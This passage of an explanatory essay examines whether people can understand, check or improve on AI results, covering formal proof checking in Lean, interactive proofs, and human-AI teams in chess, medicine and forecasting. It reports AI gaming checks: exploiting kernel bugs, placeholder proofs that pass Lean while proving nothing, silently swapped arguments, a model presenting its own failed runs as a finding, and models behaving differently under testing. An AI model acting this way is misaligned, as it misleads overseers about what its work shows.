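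The physicists found a real explanation, since they could connect the ring to a known principle and say what it was for. But as their "probably" indicates, the explanation is a reconstruction, because the program just kept whatever raised the score and had no reasons they could consult. They have also explained only part of its output. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), they published 50 designs that outperform the best human plans in simulation, partly so that other physicists could help work out why.

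As with the Riemann proof, the AI's output looked bizarre, most of the strangeness turned out to be clutter, and the core used existing ideas in a way people hadn't thought of. Two cases aren't enough to establish a rule, and people hear more about the designs that physicists manage to explain than about the ones they give up on.

### Answers that arrive faster than people absorb them

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis got more attention than any other result would get, because the problem is the most famous in mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, and Nautilus describes most of them as incomprehensible to a human mathematician. If each took one specialist a month to understand, all of them would take about 60 years of expert work.

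Dongryul Kim, a young number theorist in London, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs was directly relevant to his research. He could use the theorem to make his work easier, but the proof gave him no sense of why it was true. Several weeks later he told the *Financial Times* that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof "even to this day".

People have already started looking for other ways to prove some of OpenAI's results. One is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that puts an upper limit below 1 on β. OpenAI's model brought the limit down to 7/8. A November paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), uses another method and only gets to 599/600. That limit is much weaker, but a second proof can still be worth having if it helps people understand why there is a limit.

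In September, before either of these episodes, the mathematician Henry Cohn described the general worry as "technical debt" in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn 2026). Programmers use the term for shortcuts that work today but make every later change harder. Cohn begins by arguing that answers are of limited use without understanding, because people who lack understanding don't know what to ask. When an outsider brings mathematicians a question, it usually isn't the one whose answer would help most.

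An MRI scan, for example, used to require lying still in a tube for half an hour or more. Nautilus describes how researchers in the mid-2000s realized that a machine could build the same image from far fewer measurements, because many of the measurements could be predicted from the others. No hospital could have asked for the theorem behind this method, because nobody outside the field knew it was possible.

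Cohn then argues that people can't absorb understanding passively, however good the teacher. They have to question an idea, take it apart and rebuild it. A discovery therefore creates a lot of work for everyone else, and if nobody does it, the discovery is "just words on a page". His example is the work of a human mathematician, Shinichi Mochizuki, who published what he says is a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Cohn says that even if the proof is valid, it has had little influence because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully.

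In his view, AI makes matters worse because it is much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. It produces "math slop", which may be correct and even original but is miserable to read, and the profession gives little credit to whoever cleans it up.

The Riemann proof partly supports Cohn's argument. Alpöge admitted that his 17 million lines were slop, but AI then did most of the cleaning in days, which Cohn's essay gave little reason to expect. If that continues, the debt will take less work to clear than he feared. This doesn't affect his point about passive learning, though, and the bottleneck moves from writing explanations to reading them.

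People might not need to understand everything AI discovers. Cohn accepts that human knowledge has always had enormous gaps, and most of the 722 manuscripts may concern questions that few people will ever need to think about. The gaps become a problem when later work builds on results that nobody has understood. Suppose an AI uses theorem A to prove theorem B, then uses B to prove C. A mathematician who studies the proof of C learns that C follows from B, but has to go back two steps to find out why any of it is true. If the chain were a hundred steps long, a newcomer might never get back to the beginning.

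In the same month, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The statement accepts that AI can now solve major problems but objects to companies using famous ones as a benchmark. Solving a hard problem used to be a good sign of progress, because people could rarely do it without finding new ideas and learning to explain them. It is no longer a reliable sign once a machine can produce the solution without anyone learning anything. In Vedomosti's summary of the argument, ideas produced by AI will never fully come alive unless trained mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. The signatories fear that knowledge could stop passing from one generation of mathematicians to the next.

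Some mathematicians are glad just to have the answers. Marcus du Sautoy told the *Financial Times* that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing. Cohn remembers Maryna Viazovska solving a problem he had tried for years to solve. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution opened up new work that he could join. For other people to share du Sautoy's happiness, AI's solutions would have to open up work for them too. Viazovska's proof did this because mathematicians could read it.

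The fear about the next generation is harder to answer. Cohn thinks people learn mathematics by struggling with problems, and AI can now solve many of the problems that supervisors used to give their doctoral students. The mathematicians who studied Alpöge's proof had learned number theory by solving problems, which is how the Zagreb team could recognize the work of Tadić and Muić in code that didn't name them. According to Nautilus, many mathematicians now want students to earn their doctorates by understanding and explaining AI's proofs as well as by solving problems. Explaining a difficult proof is demanding, but no class of students has yet trained mainly that way, so nobody knows whether they could find the next theta tower in an AI's proof.

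## Can checking an answer replace understanding it?

If people can't understand AI's discoveries as fast as they arrive, they might settle for checking them. A weaker mind can sometimes check the claims of a much stronger one. Suppose a colour-blind examiner has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks whether she swapped them. If he can see the colours, he will be right every time. If he is bluffing, he can only guess, and his chance of getting through 20 rounds is

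(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million.

The examiner is now almost certain that the balls differ, although she can't see the difference. The test works because she knows whether she swapped the balls and her friend doesn't. If there were a mirror behind her, he could pass without seeing colours. His answers also don't tell her how the balls differ. He might be going by a scratch that she hasn't noticed.

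### What a limited checker can verify

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has limited time and doesn't trust the prover. The verifier can ask random questions. An honest prover can convince her of the truth, but a dishonest one has almost no chance of convincing her of something false.

A theorem known as IP = PSPACE establishes which yes-or-no questions people could settle in this way. The questions that have an interactive proof (IP) are exactly those that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory (PSPACE), even if answering took longer than the age of the universe.

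The board game Hex shows how much this covers. Two players take turns filling the cells of a board, often 11 cells by 11. A computer could find out who can force a win by trying every possible game, and it would only need to remember the one it was trying. But there are 121!, or about 8 × 10^200, orders in which to fill the board, so it would never finish. According to the theorem, a prover powerful enough to work out the answer could convince you of it in a reasonable time, even on a much larger board.

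The main trick is easiest to see with a very long sum. Suppose a formula contains 100 switches, each set to 0 or 1, and an AI tells you the sum of the formula's values over every possible setting. There are 2^100 settings, or about 10^30, so you can't add up the values yourself. You ask the AI how the total depends on the first switch, x. Say the true answer is 2x + 3, which is 3 when x is 0 and 5 when x is 1, so the true total is 8. If the AI told you the total was 10, it has to send you an expression whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, such as 4x + 3.

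You now choose a number at random from a million, put it in place of x, and ask the AI to justify the value it gets. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so unless you chose the crossing point, the AI has to defend another false total, for a sum with one fewer switch. After 100 rounds no switches are left, so you can calculate the formula's value yourself and catch the lie. If every answer is a straight line, you have at most a 100-in-a-million chance of missing the lie, and you can make that chance smaller by choosing from more numbers. More complicated formulas give curves, which can cross a few more times, but the method still works. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented it, and Adi Shamir then extended it to every problem in PSPACE.

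The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which no real AI will have. With 300 switches, an honest AI would have to add up more terms than there are atoms in the observable universe, unless it found a shortcut. The theorem also applies only to questions precise enough to turn into a formula, so it could cover whether the first player in a game can force a win, but not whether a constitution is fair.

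The verifier also becomes convinced without gaining insight. After 100 rounds you would know that the total was right, but you would have only a list of numbers and couldn't say why the total was 8. The examiner learns even less, because she knew each time whether she had swapped the balls and could have written down her friend's correct answers without him. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that this branch of computer science offers new perspectives on mathematical knowledge. It does at least show that someone can know that something is true while understanding very little about why.

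### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematical proofs are simpler to check, because a computer can read every step. Lean, the language Alpöge used for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates the search for a proof from the checking. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe how it works in *Lean*, the notes of a lecture at MIT.

1. Somebody writes the theorem in Lean, with definitions of any terms that Lean's library doesn't already contain.
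2. A person or an AI looks for a proof by any method at all. Lean turns the result into a complete record of the argument.
3. A small program called the kernel goes through the record and accepts it only if every step follows the rules.
4. The user asks Lean to list the axioms, which are the assumptions the proof takes for granted.
5. For extra security, independent checkers go through the same record.

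One of the simplest examples in the lecture is about encrypting a single bit, 0 or 1, with a key that is also a single bit. The result is 0 if the message matches the key and 1 if it doesn't. The theorem is that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the original message. If the message and key are both 1, for example, the first encryption gives 0. That doesn't match the key, so the second gives 1, which is the message. The kernel checks all four possible combinations of message and key.

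Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code. People who rely on it don't have to trust the AI that found the proof, or read the 17 million lines that Alpöge released.

A normal proof in Lean uses at most three axioms. Under the first, two statements count as the same if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat different descriptions of one thing as equal, as when 5 − 3 and 7 − 5 both stand for 2. The third lets them choose something from any collection that isn't empty, even if they can't say which thing they chose. If the author skipped a step by writing "sorry", Lean's word for a gap, the list of axioms the proof uses will include an extra one.

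But kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, according to an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but Kumar had exploited a fault in the kernel that would have let him prove anything. Lean's developers fixed the fault an hour after receiving a report.

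The same fault got past Lean's most secure procedure for checking proofs. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this fault, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. A week earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with an AI model's help, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

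Nobody is likely to trigger such bugs by accident, but an AI that gets rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof has a reason to find them, even if nobody meant it to cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead.

Using many checkers makes this kind of cheating harder. By late November, the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares checkers, had run 36 of them on the code for OpenAI's proofs about fluids. Twenty-seven accepted the code, eight couldn't handle it or ran out of time, and one, lean4lean, rejected it. The rejection is probably lean4lean's mistake, since it also rejects six other proofs that the site lists as valid.

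The 27 acceptances are weaker evidence than 27 independent checks would be, because some of the checkers are versions of one another. Even lean4lean is based on the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. All the checkers also rely on Lean's logic being consistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to think it is, but *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, a talk at a 2026 conference, says that nobody has formalized the proof.

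### Is it the theorem people meant?

A kernel can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742. If somebody carelessly defined "prime" to include every odd number, a beginner could prove the resulting statement in Lean. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't establish Goldbach's conjecture.

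Real mistakes can be harder to spot. Lean's library often gives a default answer where ordinary mathematics gives none. The graph of √x is vertical at x = 0, so it has no slope there, but Lean's standard slope function returns 0. Freer and Subramanian point out that the library can therefore state the usual rule for slopes without exceptions. A reader who didn't know about the default might conclude that the graph is flat at 0. Freer and Subramanian recommend that someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone starts work on a proof.

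An AI can also fill gaps in a proof with material that only looks like mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a team that used an automated system to translate the disproof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean's library didn't contain the number theory the system needed, so it made up placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed the translation, but only by assuming two deep theorems. By the end of June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had guided ChatGPT to a version that assumed only the axioms.

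Reading a statement is still much less work than reading a proof. In August, OpenAI published ten more results in a 249-page document. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out, anyone who trusts Lean's kernel has only twelve formal statements to check, though they also have to understand the definitions used in them. Plenty of experts can check the statement of a famous problem. It would be harder if an AI had invented both the question and the concepts in it.

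### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September as a paper for people to read and as Lean code. According to the theorem, a smooth force can make a fluid that starts at rest reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to put it into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

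In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the code doesn't follow the argument in the paper. One step in the paper limits how sharply the solution of an equation can vary, given limits on the function that goes into it. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of that function. The closest statement in the code needs m + 5, so it proves less. The paper and the code also derive different formulas, by different methods, for a limit on the effect of pressure.

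The extra derivative may not matter for the final theorem, because smooth functions have derivatives of every order. But the computer never checked the stronger claim in the paper.

Hansen's team produced the same kind of mismatch with school algebra. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factored one is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the same argument in Lean, it instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative because neither factor is. Lean accepted the code, but this did not confirm the original proof.

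These mismatches happen because an AI writing Lean code keeps revising it until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in that process rewards the AI for preserving the original argument, and if the argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by replacing it. Asking an AI to turn the code back into English doesn't solve the problem, because somebody would then have to check that translation.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in some texts is harder than telling whether any given program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst cases, so an AI could still translate most real papers well. AI can also help find the mismatches. ChatGPT identified each of the two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof in a little over three minutes once the researchers told it where to look.

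They don't say that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So people have excellent reason to believe the theorem but weaker reason to believe the paper's account of why it is true. This matters most to people who want to understand the theorem, because they will study the paper.

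The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. Sometimes outsiders can't check anything. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Where no such check exists

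Formal checking can be useful outside mathematics when people can state exactly what they want. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to check Cedar, a system that decides who may open which files. One typical rule is that a request is refused if any policy denies it, no matter how many others allow it. According to Freer and Subramanian, the Lean version of Cedar revealed four bugs that ordinary testing had missed. The proofs apply to a simplified model of the software, so Amazon also runs 100 million tests a night to compare the model with the actual software.

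In most of science, a computer can check only part of an argument. If an AI proposed a theory of superconductors, Lean could confirm that a prediction followed from the theory's equations, but only an experiment could show whether the equations described real materials. Even a long run of successful experiments might not reveal where the theory fails. Newton's theory of gravity had succeeded for more than 170 years when an astronomer announced in 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit it.

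Public policy adds the problem that people want different things. Suppose a reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres of water and already contains 80 million. An AI predicts that a storm will add 30 million and advises the operators to release 10 million first. Anyone can check that 80 + 30 − 10 = 100, but that doesn't test the forecast. If the storm brings 45 million, the reservoir will overflow by 15 million. The operators must also decide how much flood risk to accept to save water for farmers, and no proof can settle that. Mathematicians face a mild version of the same difficulty. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Alex Kontorovich says that Lean can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but not whether a theorem is interesting.

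An AI's own aims are harder still to check. Nobody has a definition of "means well" precise enough for a kernel to use. The examiner's trick with the balls is also hard to apply here, because she knew the right answer each time, while a developer who asks an AI what it wants doesn't. The developer could mix in questions whose answers she knows, but that would help only if the AI couldn't tell which ones they were. Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested.

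Developers may do better to check what an AI can do than to check its goals. They could prove, for example, that a permission system will never let an AI agent open certain files. The proof would be useful even if the agent had bad goals, as long as the agent couldn't get around the system or persuade someone to change the rules.

### Relying on judgments nobody can examine

Park argues that institutions are already starting to hand over judgment to systems whose reasoning they can't fully examine. He has in mind AI that advises on subjects such as military logistics and financial risk, and is right often enough to become indispensable. He expects officials to get used to consequential decisions whose real logic none of them can follow, and thinks the AI's fluent explanations will make this easier to accept. He believes no institution can vouch for a decision that no human understands.

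In his essay, he urges the United States to fund mathematics, and he describes kinds of decisions that could go wrong rather than actual cases where they did. And people have always relied on judgments they couldn't examine. The Simons Foundation describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where researchers can't verify every result they use and so tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. A stranger's proof written in Lean is an improvement for them because a computer can check it.

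But the stranger may not be able to explain the proof, just as Alpöge couldn't fully explain his. Lance Fortnow, one of the inventors of the method for checking long sums, writes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have explained it in writing. This is safer in mathematics than in government, because the kernel will catch nearly all the errors while people wait for the explanation.

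Park wants AI systems that do consequential reasoning to state their most important claims in a form a computer can check, and wants public institutions to have their own access to the models. In the reservoir example, the operators would receive the forecast and the calculation separately, and could ask a meteorologist about the forecast. He accepts that this wouldn't solve alignment, because a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question. But people would at least know which assumptions they still had to judge for themselves.

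### Which positions gain from checking

Being able to check an AI's answers most strengthens the case of people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect humans to stay in charge of AI they don't fully understand. An engineer who can state exactly what a circuit must do could safely use an AI's design without knowing how the AI thought of it. The case is weaker in a hospital or a ministry, where much of the work is deciding what to ask for.

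Checking answers does little to support Deutsch's claim that people can understand any explanation, since a verified proof may explain nothing to anyone. It does give people more time, because they can use a result safely while they work out why it is true. It also makes the opposite view easier to live with, because people can know that a theorem is true even if its proof will always be too long to follow.

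Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still expect disaster. People might be able to use an AI with bad aims safely for some things if it produced only proofs for a kernel to check, though it would have a strong incentive to look for another bug like Kumar's. Companies also want AI that writes software, runs businesses and gives advice, and there is no kernel to check most of that work. Checking affects the argument about gradual disempowerment least, because a worker whose job goes to an AI loses her wages even if the AI's work passes every check.

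## Do people still add anything when AI is better?

That worker would have a better chance of keeping her job if the AI did better with her help than without it. The partnership Licklider imagined between people and computers depends on the same condition. Competition gives companies a reason to keep people who can improve on what AI does alone. Companies will keep others only where the law requires it or customers insist.

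To test whether people still add anything, researchers need to compare people using AI with the AI alone. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 70 patients in 100 correctly, doctors with an AI diagnose 80, and the AI alone diagnoses 90. Researchers who compared only doctors with and without AI would report a success, without learning that the AI was more accurate on its own.

A competent person can make a better AI's results worse. Suppose an AI looks at 100 scans, each of which either shows a tumour or doesn't, and gets 90 right. A doctor gets 80 right, and her mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's. She will be right on about 8 of the 10 scans the AI got wrong, and wrong on about 18 of the 90 it got right. So they disagree on about 26 scans, and the AI is right on about 18 of those.

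If the doctor always defers to the AI, the pair gets 90 right, and if she always insists on her own view, it gets 80. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she corrects 4 of the AI's mistakes and introduces 9 new ones, so the pair gets 85. If she always knew which of them was right, they would get 98. So she can add something even though she is worse than the AI, but only if she can tell when to overrule it.

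It gets harder for people to add anything as AI improves. If the AI read 99 of 100 scans correctly, a doctor checking its work could expect to correct less than one mistake and would have about 20 chances to introduce one.

### How long people helped in chess

In June 2005 the chess computer Hydra played six games against Michael Adams, one of the best players in the world. Adams drew one and lost five. The same year, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. Hydra entered but did badly. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who used three ordinary computers and beat teams that included grandmasters.

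Garry Kasparov, who had promoted this kind of chess after losing to Deep Blue, thought the amateurs won because they worked so well with their machines. They ran several programs, noticed when the results differed and chose which lines the programs should examine more deeply. So for some years people added something to computers that could already easily beat the best human players.

The advantage of human-computer chess teams over computers alone didn't last, though the evidence on when it ended is patchy. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work, wrote that a turning point might be approaching. In a large freestyle event in 2014, human-computer teams still won more games than computers playing alone, 53 to 42. Chess programs have become far stronger since then.

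In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may consult computers. Nearly all games between leading players now end in draws, so there is little sign of human influence. This doesn't prove that the players contribute nothing, since there is a person on each side and their contributions could cancel out. But if a computer playing alone would also draw, the person can't improve the result, however well she understands the position.

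Human partners have an unusually hard time adding to a computer's play in chess, because the rules never change, the computer can practise by playing itself millions of times, and nobody can do better than perfect play. Many jobs have none of these features, so people may remain useful in them for longer. But the chess players contributed largely by deciding what the machines should analyse and choosing between them, which is also what many people expect to do in future jobs.

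### What happened when researchers tested teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

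On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If scores on a test typically varied by 10 points, the team would be about 6 points ahead of the person alone and 2 points behind the better of the two.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Where people were better, working with the AI improved on their performance alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse by 0.54. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. In another, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. Presumably the people who knew about birds could tell when the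 AI was wrong.

Teams did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative work. The AI systems are also old now. And in most of the experiments the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so those experiments didn't test arrangements where each partner does the part it is best at.

Later experiments with chatbots have mostly made this more puzzling. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored only 76 percent, against 74 for those who couldn't, even though GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points more than the doctors who worked without it.

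Members of the public did even worse. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Chatbots given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Some left out important symptoms, and others overlooked the right answer when the chatbot suggested it.

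In this case, though, "AI alone" isn't really an option. The chatbots that scored 94.9 percent were given a tidy written description, whereas a sick person has to notice her own symptoms and decide which to mention. A better chatbot could ask her more questions, but it would still depend on her answers. People often contribute information the AI can't get any other way, and experiments that give the AI all the facts at the start can't measure that.

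### One radiologist with AI against two without

The best medical evidence in favour of human-AI teams comes from a randomized trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the high-risk scans, and one read the rest.

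In one trial, screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual method, without more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though that difference could have been due to chance.

This is good news for a woman deciding whether to go for screening. But the trial had no group whose mammograms were read only by the software, so we can't tell from it how much the remaining radiologists added. They may have prevented many false alarms, or they may have dismissed some cancers that the software had correctly marked. Hospitals have good ethical and legal reasons not to try unsupervised software on tens of thousands of women, so medicine is slow to make the comparison that matters most for radiologists' future.

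### A tie in forecasting

Forecasting offers a cleaner test, because people and AI can answer the same questions and wait to see what happens. The website Metaculus regularly sets ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that big about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

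Other competitions also suggest that AI has caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute states its conclusion in the title of *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) withdraws his claim of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political and social questions. He has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in their success, but the competition results support him.

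When Wilson ranked the ten professionals and all the bots individually, four of the professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of the best ten trailed the professionals by a quarter of a point and a team of all 274 trailed by about 12.

A tie between people and bots is encouraging for partnerships, because two equally good forecasters who make different mistakes can do better by averaging their answers. Even a weaker forecaster can help. Suppose an AI's estimates of how many cars a company will sell are typically off by a, a person's are typically off by b, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Giving the person's estimate some weight improves on the AI alone only if

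ρ < a/b.

If the AI is typically off by 8,000 cars and the person by 10,000, the person's estimate helps as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. If the correlation is 0.5, the best mixture gives the person's estimate a weight of about 29 percent and is typically off by about 7,560 cars, which is over 5 percent better than the AI alone.

Now suppose a new AI is typically off by only 4,000. The person's accuracy and the 0.5 correlation between her errors and the AI's haven't changed, but a/b has fallen to 0.4, so listening to her makes the forecast worse. She could become useful again if her errors were less correlated with the AI's, for example because she relied on information it doesn't have. Getting most of her ideas from the AI would increase the correlation and make her less useful.

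The Metaculus contests don't measure how well a professional and a bot would do working together. If AI keeps improving at anything like its recent pace, there may not be much time to test this while people still add something.

### Doing research and choosing what to do

Research has more room for people, because much of it is deciding what is worth doing. The research group Epoch AI has been testing whether AI can do its employees' work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), its researcher Anson Ho gave AI three of his tasks. The AI built a web page that gave wrong numbers, wrote an article he would rather have rewritten from scratch, and made up footnotes while copying another article to a website.

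*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about those models. A person who noticed the mistake would have saved the experiment.

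In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met Epoch's standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work wouldn't have solved the problem.

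Epoch compared AI with its employees but didn't measure how well the two did together. Still, its employees can turn a flawed draft into something fit to publish, so people do add something to AI alone on these tasks. Their contribution can disappear one task at a time. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

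Ho expects people to move on to whatever AI still can't do. For example, if AI gets better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, the staff will add the most by asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks this can continue for a surprisingly long time, though not forever.

AI's weaknesses are also getting harder to find. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who writes about how people use AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He says it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors. This is bad for partnerships between people and AI, because a person who can't tell where the AI is weak can only guess when to trust it.

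Originality may be one of AI's remaining weaknesses. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, which the agents had never seen. They spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments but achieved at most 15 percent of the published technique's improvement. The study tested only one technique, so the agents might do better on others.

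A larger experiment had a similar result. Over 12 weeks, 936 AI agents each chose their own hypotheses within broad themes and wrote up a study, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. Their studies were rated more rigorous and clearer than recent papers by people, but only 20 percent introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 89 percent of the human papers. Language models did at least some of the rating, and it isn't clear that they can recognize a good new idea.

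*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would agree 77 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 60 percent or more about one time in 26, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored about as well as guessing and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored worse. Models had become much better at mathematics in the meantime, so this kind of judgment doesn't seem to come automatically with other abilities.

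AI also seems to overrate finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which AI does real freelance jobs, such as designing a ring, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. When the Center tried AI judges instead, they gave one model almost three times the score it deserved, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one architecture job, the model had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, while the actual 3D design was flawed. Anyone who opened the design could see the flaw, but the AI judges weren't good at using the software.

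Yet AI has already come up with better ideas than experts where it could measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten faults in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could try something, look at the score and try again, so nobody had to judge in advance which ideas were promising.

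People may keep an advantage in choosing problems after AI becomes better at solving them. Jedlička (2026) says in *Quo Vadis?* that a scientist's role can already shrink to setting the objective, prompting the AI and supervising it. That role would still be important if people were good at it and AI wasn't. But an agent that can run a thousand experiments doesn't need much taste, because it can test the bad ideas along with the good ones. People's judgment matters most where experiments take years or where nobody can agree on how to score the results.

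### Do people lose the skill they would contribute?

A doctor can correct an AI's mistakes only if she can still spot them herself. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After the clinics adopted AI, doctors used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before adoption with those done without it in the three months after.

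Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less attentive when they work without it.

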